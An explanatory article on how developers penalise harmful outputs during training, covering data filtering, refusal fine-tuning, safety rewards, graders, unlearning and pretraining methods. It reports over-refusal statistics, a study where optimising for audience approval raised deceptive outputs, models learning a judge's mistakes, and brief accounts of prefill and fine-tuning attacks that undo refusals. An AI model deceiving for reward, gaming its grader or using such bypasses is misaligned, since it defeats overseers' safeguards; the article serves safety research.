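# Training-time penalties on harmful model outputs: methods, costs and mandatory use

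## What a training-time penalty is and where it acts

A training-time penalty is any change that developers make to a model's training data, loss or reward so that it produces fewer harmful outputs. A harmful output is text or an action that a stated standard classes as morally objectionable or dangerous. Instructions for making a weapon, racist abuse and invented casualty figures in a news post count under almost any such standard. So does a command that wipes someone else's files, when the model is a software agent that can act on a computer. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current agents, routinely use these penalties. A penalty's effect depends a good deal on where in training developers apply it.

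### How training changes a model's probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply *y* to a request *x* is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \Pr(y_1 \mid x)\times\Pr(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\times\cdots\times\Pr(y_n \mid x, y_1,\ldots,y_{n-1})$$

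If the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it, the reply has a probability of 0.18, the product of the three. Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. The model's parameters, or weights, determine that rule, and every stage of training adjusts the weights.

Pretraining comes first and takes the most data. The standard objective is to adjust the model's parameters to maximize the log probability it gives to each token that actually comes next, summed over the whole corpus (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2026). With its sign flipped, this sum becomes a loss, the number that training minimizes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, with about 500 billion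 parameters and pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies, often tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Only the reply counts towards the loss, with the request as context, so training raises Pr(*y* | *x*) for the example replies without teaching the model to imitate the requests.

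In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of copying examples. A scoring procedure gives each reply a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In mathematics or coding, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward. For qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, annotators rank several replies to the same request, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to reproduce the rankings and score new replies. Annotators usually rank replies rather than rate them numerically because, as Xiao and Zhu explain, they find it hard to agree on a rating standard.

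### Why harmful outputs arise without a penalty

The pretraining objective does not measure harm. The loss falls when the model predicts text well, whether that text is a threat or a cake recipe, and web text contains plenty of both. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how models absorb toxic material and private information during pretraining. Removing obviously harmful text does not fully solve the problem. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns that a model may combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a dangerous synthesis, though neither subject is a problem alone. A base model asked how to build a bomb will produce some plausible continuation, which could be a lecture, a joke or an answer.

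Reinforcement learning can cause harm in a different way, because a reward for finishing a task may not account for harm done along the way. Text-adventure games that award points for theft or violence pose the same problem for agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested for this problem in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose between two versions of each text, and El and Zou trained the models on the versions the readers preferred. In a variant, they also trained the models to predict the readers' comments. A separate model then checked the texts for deception and other harms.

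Harm went up in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. With the variant, the rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama. Several of the headline increases are large only in relative terms. For example, a 57% rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches took the rate from 0.91% to 1.43%. The same training improved Qwen's win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The experiment supports the modest claim that harm can increase when the reward does not account for it, but it is weaker evidence that a model has to deceive in order to win.

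### One request, three points of entry

Suppose a user asks a model how to make a bomb from household materials. During training, a developer can shape the model's response to such a request through the data, the loss or the reward.

Before pretraining, the developer can search the corpus for bomb-making manuals and delete them, so that the model has fewer examples to learn from. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) calls filtering the most common method at this stage, but notes that most safety training happens later. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple rules, such as lists of web addresses and profanities, that remove only a small amount of harmful content. Beam's filters covered sexual content and personal data, among other things. Reflection AI left detection tailored to individual harms for future models, so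 a bomb-making manual with clean language and no names may well have stayed in the corpus.

The developer can also change the supervised fine-tuning data by pairing the bomb request with a refusal. The loss formula doesn't change, and the example doesn't contain the instructions. Replies with instructions still become less likely, because the probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1. If a base model gives 30% to replies with instructions, 5% to refusals and 65% to everything else, and fine-tuning raises refusals to 95%, only 5% remains for all other replies.

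Reflection AI generated such examples by giving a model its written safety policy along with each request and sampling several answers. A judge model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. Reflection AI then trained on the remaining answers without the policy text, so that the model's behaviour would not depend on seeing the policy. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the trained model's fine-tuning data.

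Changing the loss itself is more direct. The developer takes a reply that contains bomb instructions, flags it as harmful, and adds a term to the loss that grows with the probability the model gives to that reply. The penalty weight, λ, sets how much this term counts relative to the rest of the loss. Training then lowers the probability of the flagged reply, even if no one has written a refusal to replace it. But the term does not determine which replies become more likely instead. They could be refusals, gibberish or the same instructions in other words, which is a reason to supply an example of a good reply as well.

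To apply the penalty through the reward, the developer lets the model respond to the bomb request in its own words and scores the response. Beam's judge labels each reply as answering, refusing or pivoting (steering towards something harmless). Answering fails if the request is harmful, and refusing or pivoting fails if it is harmless. If a user has hidden the bomb request in a cipher, the judge also receives the plain version, and for agents it receives the unsafe action the model should avoid. Reflection AI gave these safety tasks a fixed 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Other developers train a separate reward model for safety and add its score to the helpfulness score in a weighted sum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this method.

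Reinforcement learning covers more cases than fixed examples do, because the judge scores whatever the model writes, including evasions and half-answers that nobody thought to put in a dataset. The model also learns the judge's mistakes, since training follows the score even when it is wrong.

### Safeguards that act only in use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes safeguards that are "baked into the model parameters" from those that monitor and control a model during deployment. An output filter is the standard example of the second kind. The model may write bomb instructions in full, but a classifier then flags the text and the software withholds it. Filtering does not change the model's output probabilities.

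A developer can tighten a filter without retraining the model, but the filter adds computation and delay to every request. It also protects only people who use the developer's service. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, whereas the effects of a training-time penalty are carried in the parameters, though they may not last long. Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful examples were enough to undo safety training.

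Instructing the model before each conversation to be truthful or to avoid toxic content also leaves its parameters unchanged, so this method belongs with the filters. El and Zou's models were given such an instruction, and their deception still rose.

The same classifier can be used to block finished replies and to supply part of the reward that changes the model during training. Using it for both is risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the problem that a monitor can become less reliable once training has optimised the model against its scores. The model may have learned to avoid the harmful outputs that the classifier detects while still producing those it misses, so it seems safer to keep at least one filter out of training. Developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, on the assumption that each will sometimes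 fail.

### Making an output unlikely and removing the knowledge behind it

A model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still be able to produce the explanation. Suppose the reply with instructions begins with the word "Sure", and training cuts the probability of that first token from 0.6 to 0.0006. Because the reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, as described earlier, the entire reply becomes a thousand times less likely even if the probabilities of all later tokens are unchanged. Some interfaces let a user write the opening words of the model's reply. If the user writes "Sure", the model generates the rest with the same probabilities as before. Reflection AI trains against this by including conversations that have already gone wrong and computing the loss only on the last turn, in which the model recovers and refuses.

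Training of that sort deepens the suppression but may leave the knowledge intact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain. Filtering the pretraining data comes closer to removing the knowledge, since the model never learns the material. In the survey's example, filtered models with 6.9 billion parameters stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas a few dozen examples can undo refusal training. The comparison is loose, because breaking a refusal only restores a willingness to answer, but the benefit of filtering is that an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

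Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge after training, which is called unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) grades the results by how much of the knowledge survives. At the weakest level, the model only stops producing the material under ordinary prompts, and most methods that adjust parameters along the gradient of a loss fall into this group. At the middle level, the knowledge is weaker but still present. The strongest level, true forgetting, would hold even against an attacker who has the parameters, and no one yet knows how to achieve it in a large model. According to *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey, part of the reason is that real removal often requires modifying all the parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful.

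Whether suppression is enough depends on the harm. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats dangerous knowledge and toxic language as separate problems with different mechanisms inside the model. Toxicity is a tendency to write in a certain way, and anyone can compose an insult without help, so the concern is how often ordinary users encounter one. Making toxic outputs less likely addresses that. With a method for enhancing a pathogen, even one determined person getting past the refusal may be unacceptable, so it matters much more whether the model still contains the knowledge.

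### What developers and regulators need to know

Developers who apply a penalty, and anyone who has to judge them, need to know whether it works. In Reflection AI's own test, Beam refuses or pivots on 88.9% of harmful requests. The test scores replies in much the same way as the judge that supplied the reward, so the result is better evidence that Beam learned the behavior it was trained on than that it would withstand an attack Reflection AI had not foreseen.

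A penalty on harmful outputs can also make a model less willing to help with harmless requests. During reinforcement learning, the model that received Beam's safety training became 8.3% better, in relative terms, at refusing harmful requests, while its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage merged its behaviour with that of a model trained for capability, which reversed about half of the gain in refusal and most of the loss in compliance. The finished Beam complies with 81.5% of the harmless requests in the test and declines or deflects the rest. Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal, and they call a loss of capability from safety training the safety tax.

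The remaining question is whether the law should require training-time penalties, at least for the largest training projects. The economic argument for requiring them is that the public usually bears the harm from deception and disinformation, while the company that deploys the model collects the revenue. El and Zou use this to explain why incentives for safety are weak. A legislator who accepts the argument still has to choose whether to prescribe a method or a result. A duty to train against harmful outputs would achieve little if a few dozen examples could reverse the training, and it could do some damage if models began refusing ordinary questions about medicine or chemistry.

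## Deciding what counts as harmful and scoring it

Every training-time penalty depends on a harm score, a number for how harmful an output is. To produce one, people have to agree on a standard, and then a person or program has to apply it to a very large amount of text. Most of the research is about applying the standard. For example, in the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) assume that the "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated, and treat policy design as out of scope. That is a reasonable division of labour, but accurate scoring does not fix a bad standard.

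### Writing the standard

Mu and colleagues use two linked policies. A content policy sorts requests into areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and into finer categories within each. A behaviour policy sets the right response for each category, which may be a brief refusal, a more sympathetic refusal or compliance. For example, the model should help a user classify a hateful message but should not write one itself.

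Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists considerations that make a possible harm count for more or less. They include how likely and severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and whether the information is freely available anyway. Harm that Claude causes directly counts for more than harm that someone else causes with its help. The document gives no formula for combining these considerations.

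Askell and colleagues keep absolute rules for a few cases, such as help with biological weapons. They accept that rules are more predictable than judgement and make violations easier to identify, but argue that rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. Judgement is hard to turn into a harm score, however, because two careful graders could agree on every fact about a reply and still score it differently if they weigh the considerations differently.

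### People and models as graders

Human raters need detailed instructions. In an example from Mu and colleagues, raters score replies from 1 to 7. A short apology with a clear refusal gets 7, each fault such as a judgemental tone lowers the score by a point, and any reply with disallowed content gets 1. When the instructions don't cover something, raters rely on their own assumptions. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such an error or changing the policy often means paying for new ratings.

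Developers now use language models to do much of the judging and scoring of harmful outputs. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, the model uses a constitution of written principles to critique and revise its own responses during training (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic, Claude also uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and the company can train later models on the results. Mu and colleagues object that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the definition of harm to the grading model.

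Their alternative is to break the policy into small yes-or-no propositions, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply criticises the user's morals". They found that models answer narrow questions like these more accurately than they apply a whole policy at once. For each proposition, the software reads off the probability that the grading model gives to "yes". A weighted sum of the results then goes on top of the ordinary reward for helpfulness:

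$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here φ is usually the grader's probability that one proposition is true of the reply, and *w* is that proposition's weight. For the earlier request for bomb-making instructions, made-up weights might be +2 for refusing, −1 for a judgemental tone and −4 for giving the instructions. A reply that almost certainly refuses (0.95) but probably lectures the user (0.8) scores 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1. A polite refusal scores about 1.9, and a reply that very probably contains the instructions (0.9) scores −3.6. Mu and colleagues had a model write replies of known quality, then fitted the weights so that better replies scored higher.

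On a measure that combines safety with usefulness, the model trained on rules scored 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The human ratings apparently lowered the score, mainly by making the model refuse safe requests. The quality of the grader matters a great deal, however. On 518 replies that the researchers labelled themselves, the largest grader judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

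Reading a probability from the model also gives a finer score than asking it for a number. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that Llama3-70B-Instruct, when asked to score replies between 0 and 1, nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper therefore uses the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" as the score. The subtraction helps when a rule is irrelevant to the conversation, such as a rule about animal protection in an exchange about cybercrime, because both probabilities are then low and the score stays close to zero.

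### Trained classifiers and probes

A large grading model is too expensive to run over an entire pretraining corpus, so developers often train a small classifier to imitate one. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Pretraining*, using a written scale from 0 to 5. Mild swearing scores 1, stereotypes about a social group score 3, and hate speech or instructions for illegal acts score 5. A text gets the highest score that any part of it deserves. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages, then trained small text classifiers to predict its scores. They paired the classifier they chose with a mid-sized language model and used the higher of the two scores for each page.

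A probe is even cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The best-documented use of probes as a reward concerns false statements, not moral harm. *Features as Rewards*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes training probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT to find factual claims that the model had made up and to grade its attempts to correct them. Gemini 2.5 with web search supplied the labels for training the probes, and the probes' grades served as the reward. Each correction cost about 90 times less to grade than it would have with Gemini as the judge.

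Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but that figure includes the effect of probes that keep checking the model in use and prompt it to correct itself. Only about 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. The probes read a frozen copy of the model instead of the one in training, so the model could not raise its reward merely by rearranging its activations. They remained accurate after training, which is encouraging, but it is unclear whether a probe for cruelty or manipulation would stay as accurate. A model may have a clearer internal signal for whether it is guessing at a date than for whether a joke is degrading.

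Published accounts of current models mostly describe using language models as graders. Anthropic grades against its constitution, and Reflection AI used a judge model to grade Beam's replies. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a reward that depends on the severity of the harm. Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI also added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to the safeguards around its deployed models, but it has not documented them as part of the training reward. Developers give less detail about data filters. In a summary published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI describes the audio and video used to train GPT-6 Astra as "filtered for quality and safety", which could mean almost any standard.

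### Flags, grades and context

The simplest harm score is a binary flag, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It is easy to check and suits absolute prohibitions. When it is used as a penalty, though, a reply with one careless hint loses as much reward as a reply with full instructions, so training does not favour the less dangerous reply.

A graded score avoids this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the reward OpenAI used to train GPT-5. This reward penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and encourages helpfulness, including indirect help such as a safe alternative. A model can therefore earn some reward by explaining a hazardous process in general terms and leaving out the steps that someone could act on. GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and its remaining failures were less severe.

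The quality of severity scores depends on the raters' judgment. Human annotators rated the severity of each immoral act from 1 to 3 in Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text-adventure games used to test the morality of game-playing agents. Later researchers found the ratings inconsistent and highly dependent on the annotator. A coarse scale with clear definitions may work better than a fine one that raters apply differently.

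A grader's accuracy also depends on how much context it sees. Askell and colleagues want Claude to answer someone who asks how to whittle a knife, but not someone who adds that they want the knife to kill their sister. The instructions could be identical in both cases, so a grader that sees only the reply would have to give them the same score. Similarly, a monitor cannot judge a coding agent's command to delete a folder without knowing whose folder it is.

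A request does not show who sent it, so Askell and colleagues suggest imagining the same message from 1,000 users and choosing the best response to all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are probably curious or cautious, the answer is easy to find, and it helps people avoid accidents. But refusing a sufficiently dangerous task could be right even if only one sender in a million meant harm. This amounts to estimating expected harm and benefit without numbers.

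OpenAI's approach for GPT-5 puts less weight on guessing the user's intentions and more on what the reply would enable. That seems sensible for a reward, since the grader can inspect the reply but can't rely on what a user says about their motives. The grader still needs to see the conversation, because harm can build up over several innocent-looking steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context, without an explicitly harmful request.

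### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 1% of them are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It makes 90 correct flags (90% of 100) and 495 wrong ones (5% of 9,900), so about 85% of its flags are wrong.

The cause is the base rate, the share of outputs that are harmful to begin with. If *h* is the base rate, *r* the share of harmful outputs that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

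$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{(1-h)f}{hr + (1-h)f}$$

Raising *r* barely helps, since 83% of the classifier's flags would still be wrong even if it caught all 100 harmful outputs. Cutting *f* from 5% to 0.5% instead would lower the share of wrong flags to about 35%. This share also depends on how common harmful outputs are in the test set. If 10% of the outputs were harmful, only a third of the original classifier's flags would be wrong, so a test set with a high proportion of harmful examples will make a classifier look much more trustworthy than it is on ordinary outputs.

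Some developers accept more wrong flags on purpose. Maini and colleagues take the higher of two scores, which catches more harmful text but also wrongly flags more harmless text. If two classifiers like the one above made their mistakes independently, flagging everything that either one flagged would produce 99 correct flags and about 965 wrong ones. That can be worthwhile when a wrong flag means losing one web page out of billions, but it is less so when each flag lowers a reward, because wrong flags on harmless answers teach a model to refuse.

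The mistakes are also often systematic. When Maini and colleagues tested several small models as graders, Llama 3.1-8B gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses. The explanation it generated was "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure", apparently because the article jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball of radiation. Qwen 2.5-1.5B labelled a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens as containing illegal activity. The researchers chose Qwen 2.5-7B, which gave the most reliable scores of the models they tried. Isolated errors would probably do little damage in training, since they don't push the model in any consistent direction. Errors that recur on the same kind of text are more serious, because a model can learn to avoid that kind of text altogether.

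### Dialects and minority groups

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) tested several ways to make language models less toxic. The methods reduced the models' ability to predict text in African American English and text mentioning minority groups more than their ability to predict comparable text in white-aligned English. The researchers traced the problem to the toxicity datasets, in which dialect features and the names of minority groups often appeared in posts labelled toxic. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

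In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues found that their filtered models lost coverage of text about marginalised groups and of text in those groups' dialects. Human raters also often disagreed with the classifier about the outputs it still scored as highly toxic after strong filtering. The classifier's scores alone would not have revealed either problem.

The conditions for this bias persist, although classifiers have improved since then. Maini and colleagues point out that developers still filter recent pretraining corpora with a toxicity classifier from 2019. They trained their own replacement partly on 3,000 toxic examples from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and on thousands of abusive posts from other sources. Most of the harmless examples were ordinary web pages. Unless enough of those pages mention the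 same groups, the classifier could again learn to associate mentions of them with toxicity. The researchers tested it against GPT-4o-mini's scores, so a bias that the two models share would not count as an error.

A language model that grades outputs against written rules can at least consider what a sentence means, but it may have a different kind of bias. Sagar's *Patronus* cites research in which models used as moral annotators defaulted to the values of Western, educated, rich and democratic societies. A developer can test a grader for dialect bias fairly easily by writing the same harmless sentences in two dialects and comparing how often it flags each version. Differences in moral outlook are harder to test for because people disagree on the right answer.

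### One moral score or several

A single harm score doesn't show why an output is objectionable. Sagar's agent, MFT Patronus, instead uses five scores based on moral foundations theory. This psychological theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposing vice, such as harm or cheating. Critics have questioned how well it applies across populations, but researchers often use it to describe how people's moral priorities differ.

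The agent plays text-adventure games from Jiminy Cricket. For each possible action it has a Q-value, an estimate of the future game reward that the action will bring. Sagar lowers the Q-value of actions that lead to vices and raises it for those that lead to virtues:

$$Q' = Q - 10\sum_i w_i\,(\text{vice}_i - \text{virtue}_i)$$

Each vice or virtue is scored as either 1 or 0. The weights *w* add up to 1 and represent a moral profile. Sagar took three profiles from survey averages for American liberals, moderates and conservatives, and gave a fourth equal weights. Under the liberal profile, an action loses 2.62 points if it counts only as harm and 1.74 if it counts only as defying authority. Under the conservative profile, the losses are 1.95 and 2.15. Agents with different profiles can therefore choose different actions in the same situation.

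With equal weights, Patronus completed 6.3% of the games on average, against 6.6% for an agent with no moral penalty, and did about a third as much wrong for each percentage point completed. An older agent, penalised by a classifier that only separates right from wrong, completed 5.0% and behaved no better than the unpenalised one. The comparison favours Patronus because Sagar counted its wrongs with the same labels that guided its actions. With completion rates this low, the results are also weak evidence of how an agent that plays well would behave.

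The accuracy of the labels is doubtful. Qwen3-14B assigned them in three runs that agreed very closely, but when Sagar checked 150 of them by hand, only 70.7% seemed fully correct and 19.3% seemed entirely wrong. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore not evidence of accuracy. In the game Enchanter, for example, the player gets a warning when trying to enter a dangerous area. Qwen labelled these warnings as care, so the agents earned moral credit for walking towards danger. When Enchanter is excluded, the apparent gain in virtue almost disappears, although the reduction in vice remains.

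The games also don't test the profiles very thoroughly. Harm accounts for 63.5% of the 767 labels, and sanctity for just one label. The liberal agent caused the least harm and the conservative agent the most, as expected from their weights. But the two cheated equally often, although the liberal profile puts more weight on fairness. Separate scores are still useful for working out why an agent avoided an action, but there is little evidence so far that developers can use them to tune an agent's moral priorities.

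### Training towards an ethical theory

Another response to moral disagreement is to choose an ethical theory openly and train a model to follow it. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, for utilitarianism (produce the most good), deontology (keep to one's duties) and virtue ethics (act as a person of good character would). It used dilemmas with two options each. In one, a soldier has to decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each dilemma under each theory and picked an option. In the soldier's dilemma, it chose killing under utilitarianism and refusing to kill under the other two.

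An and Du kept 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 others for testing. They trained a separate copy of the model for each theory. A choice that matched the theory earned 3 points, a mismatch lost 1, and an unclear answer lost 3. The model could earn up to 2 more points for using words associated with the theory, so a mismatch with the full bonus scored 1 point, still less than a match with no bonus.

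| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on virtue ethics brought no improvement, possibly because the model already leaned that way. The other two copies clearly shifted on dilemmas they had not seen. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because the three scores in each row add up to 1 and the calculation magnifies differences between theories. A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test dilemmas during training, which makes the results look better. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then got worse.

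Some theories are precise enough that no grader has to interpret them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) wrote two formulas for what an agent should value. One counts only the agent's own gain, and the other also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, an idea from Kant. They calculated the best moves in simple economic games under each formula and fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o on each set of answers. The differences carried over to other tasks. When asked about driverless cars that would sacrifice passengers to save more lives, the self-interested version, unlike the Kantian one, became less willing to buy such a car if family members would be inside.

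Experiments like these suggest that developers can train a model towards a chosen theory. They do not settle which theory to choose, and disagreement about that becomes more serious if a law makes the penalty compulsory. If developers choose no theory, the model still won't be neutral. An and Du's model favoured virtue ethics before they had rewarded it for anything. When Lu and colleagues had unmodified GPT-4o set prices in a simulated market, using prompts that hinted at collusion, its prices were close to a monopolist's.

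## Acting during pretraining

Once a classifier has scored the pretraining corpus, the developer has to decide what to do with the passages it flags. Deleting them works well for some kinds of harm but can backfire for others, because a model that has never seen abuse or a dangerous request may handle one badly. The other methods keep the text, or at least its subject, and change what the model learns from it.

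### What to do with a flagged passage

Suppose the corpus contains a forum thread in which one user posts a racist insult and a moderator explains why the post breaks the rules. Under the standard objective, the model learns to predict both messages, so it gets better at writing racist insults and at moderating them.

A developer who filters by document removes a whole thread if its average harm score passes a threshold, and can repeat some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same. If the thread contains an insult and a moderator's explanation, filtering removes both. Removing only the insult would keep the explanation, but without the post it refers to.

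Loss masking keeps the thread whole and ignores the insult when computing the loss. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, write the loss for a document as

$$L = -\sum_i \big[(1-l_i)\log p_i + l_i f_i\big]$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a token given all the tokens before it, and *l* is 1 if the classifier flagged the token and 0 otherwise. Masking sets *f* to zero for flagged tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the insult. But the insult is still in the context when the model predicts the moderator's reply, and that reply is hard to predict well without some understanding of what was wrong with the post.

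A milder version, reward-weighted regression, gives flagged text less weight instead of none. It multiplies each sentence's log probability by exp(*R*/β), where *R* is a reward (here, minus the probability that the sentence is toxic) and β sets how sharply the weights differ. With β at 0.5, a harmless sentence has a weight of 1 and a certainly toxic one about 0.14, so training still makes the toxic sentence more likely, but more slowly.

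Unlikelihood training pushes in the opposite direction. It sets *f* to log(1 − *p*), which penalises the model for giving a flagged token a high probability. With a penalty weight λ, the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_{\text{harmless}} \log p_i \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{flagged}} \log(1-p_i)$$

With λ at 1, a flagged token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01, so the penalty fades as the token becomes less likely. Classifiers usually flag whole sentences, so the penalty also falls on the ordinary words that make up most of a toxic sentence. Wrong flags do more damage than they do under masking, because the penalty trains the model to avoid harmless text, while masking only prevents it from learning from that text.

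Wang and colleagues tested masking and unlikelihood on OLMo 1B, a small open model, by mixing toxic Reddit threads into the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining. They had to limit the unlikelihood term to sentences that the classifier scored above 0.99 for toxicity, since penalising the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse. Even then, its perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, against 17.1 with masking. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

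Both methods produced models whose activations separated toxic comments from harmless ones more clearly than those of a model trained normally on the same threads. The normally trained model also wrote the most toxic text. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition. A model apparently needs toxic text in its training data to learn to recognise it, but does not need to be trained to generate it.

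With tagging, the developer marks the insult with a special token and trains on all the text with the ordinary loss, so the model learns to associate this kind of text with the token. When the model generates text, the software can begin each output with a token for acceptable text, or avoid continuations that make the token for harmful text likely. But the model can still write the insult, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose which token to supply.

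The last option is to have another language model rewrite the thread as an account of what happened and why it was harmful, then replace the original with that account. Rewriting takes much more compute than deletion because a language model has to process every flagged passage. That model's mistakes also end up in the corpus.

### An early comparison

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared most of these methods under the same conditions. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, using filtering, tagging, unlikelihood training and two forms of reward weighting. With each method, they trained separate models to produce less toxic language, less personal information and fewer violations of a Python style guide.

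Tagging gave the best balance overall. On a classifier's scale from 0 to 1, text from the ordinary model had an average toxicity of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for text from the tagged model. The same classifier supplied the tags, so part of the drop may come from toxic text that it misses. The tagged models roughly matched the ordinary ones on tests of language understanding but were worse at writing working code.

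Filtering also removed a lot of unwanted text, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general capability more than any other method. The researchers estimated capability mainly from how closely a model's text distribution matched that of the much larger GPT-3. Unlikelihood training gave inconsistent results. On toxicity it withstood adversarial prompts better than any other method, but the model had very low accuracy on a reading test. On personal information it withstood adversarial prompts worst. Reward weighting did little to reduce unwanted text and greatly reduced capability.

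Korbak and colleagues also tested whether developers could introduce the penalty later. They took an ordinary model halfway through pretraining and used tags only for the second half. Its average score for personal information fell to 0.0018, compared with 0.0013 with tags from the start, even though half of the training budget is far more than developers normally spend on fine-tuning. This favours starting early, but none of the models was safe against a determined attacker. Over ten rounds of automated adversarial prompting, their scores kept getting worse without levelling off. The models were also tiny by current standards (Reflection AI's Beam has about 4,000 times as many parameters), so the ranking of the methods is a better guide than the exact scores.

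### Rewriting, refusals and tags together

Maini and colleagues combined several of these methods in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used the 0 to 5 harm scores described earlier to decide how to treat each web page, and left pages that scored 0 unchanged.

Llama 3.1-8B rewrites pages that score 1 to 3, with instructions to give context before any sensitive idea, explain how a reader might misunderstand it, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. One page showed a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with only a short caption as explanation. The new version is a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were and why they were wrong. The researchers produced about 100 billion tokens of such text in 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures.

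Pages that score 4 or 5 become dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The software sometimes replaces the speaker labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. Llama then turns the dialogues into articles about the ethics of the subject, which the researchers call moral education.

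Finally, the software inserts a special marker only into harmful passages, at random positions amounting to 5% of their length. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. A text-generation method called SafeBeam relies on this marker. At each step, the software extends several candidate replies by one token and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half in which the marker is most likely and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

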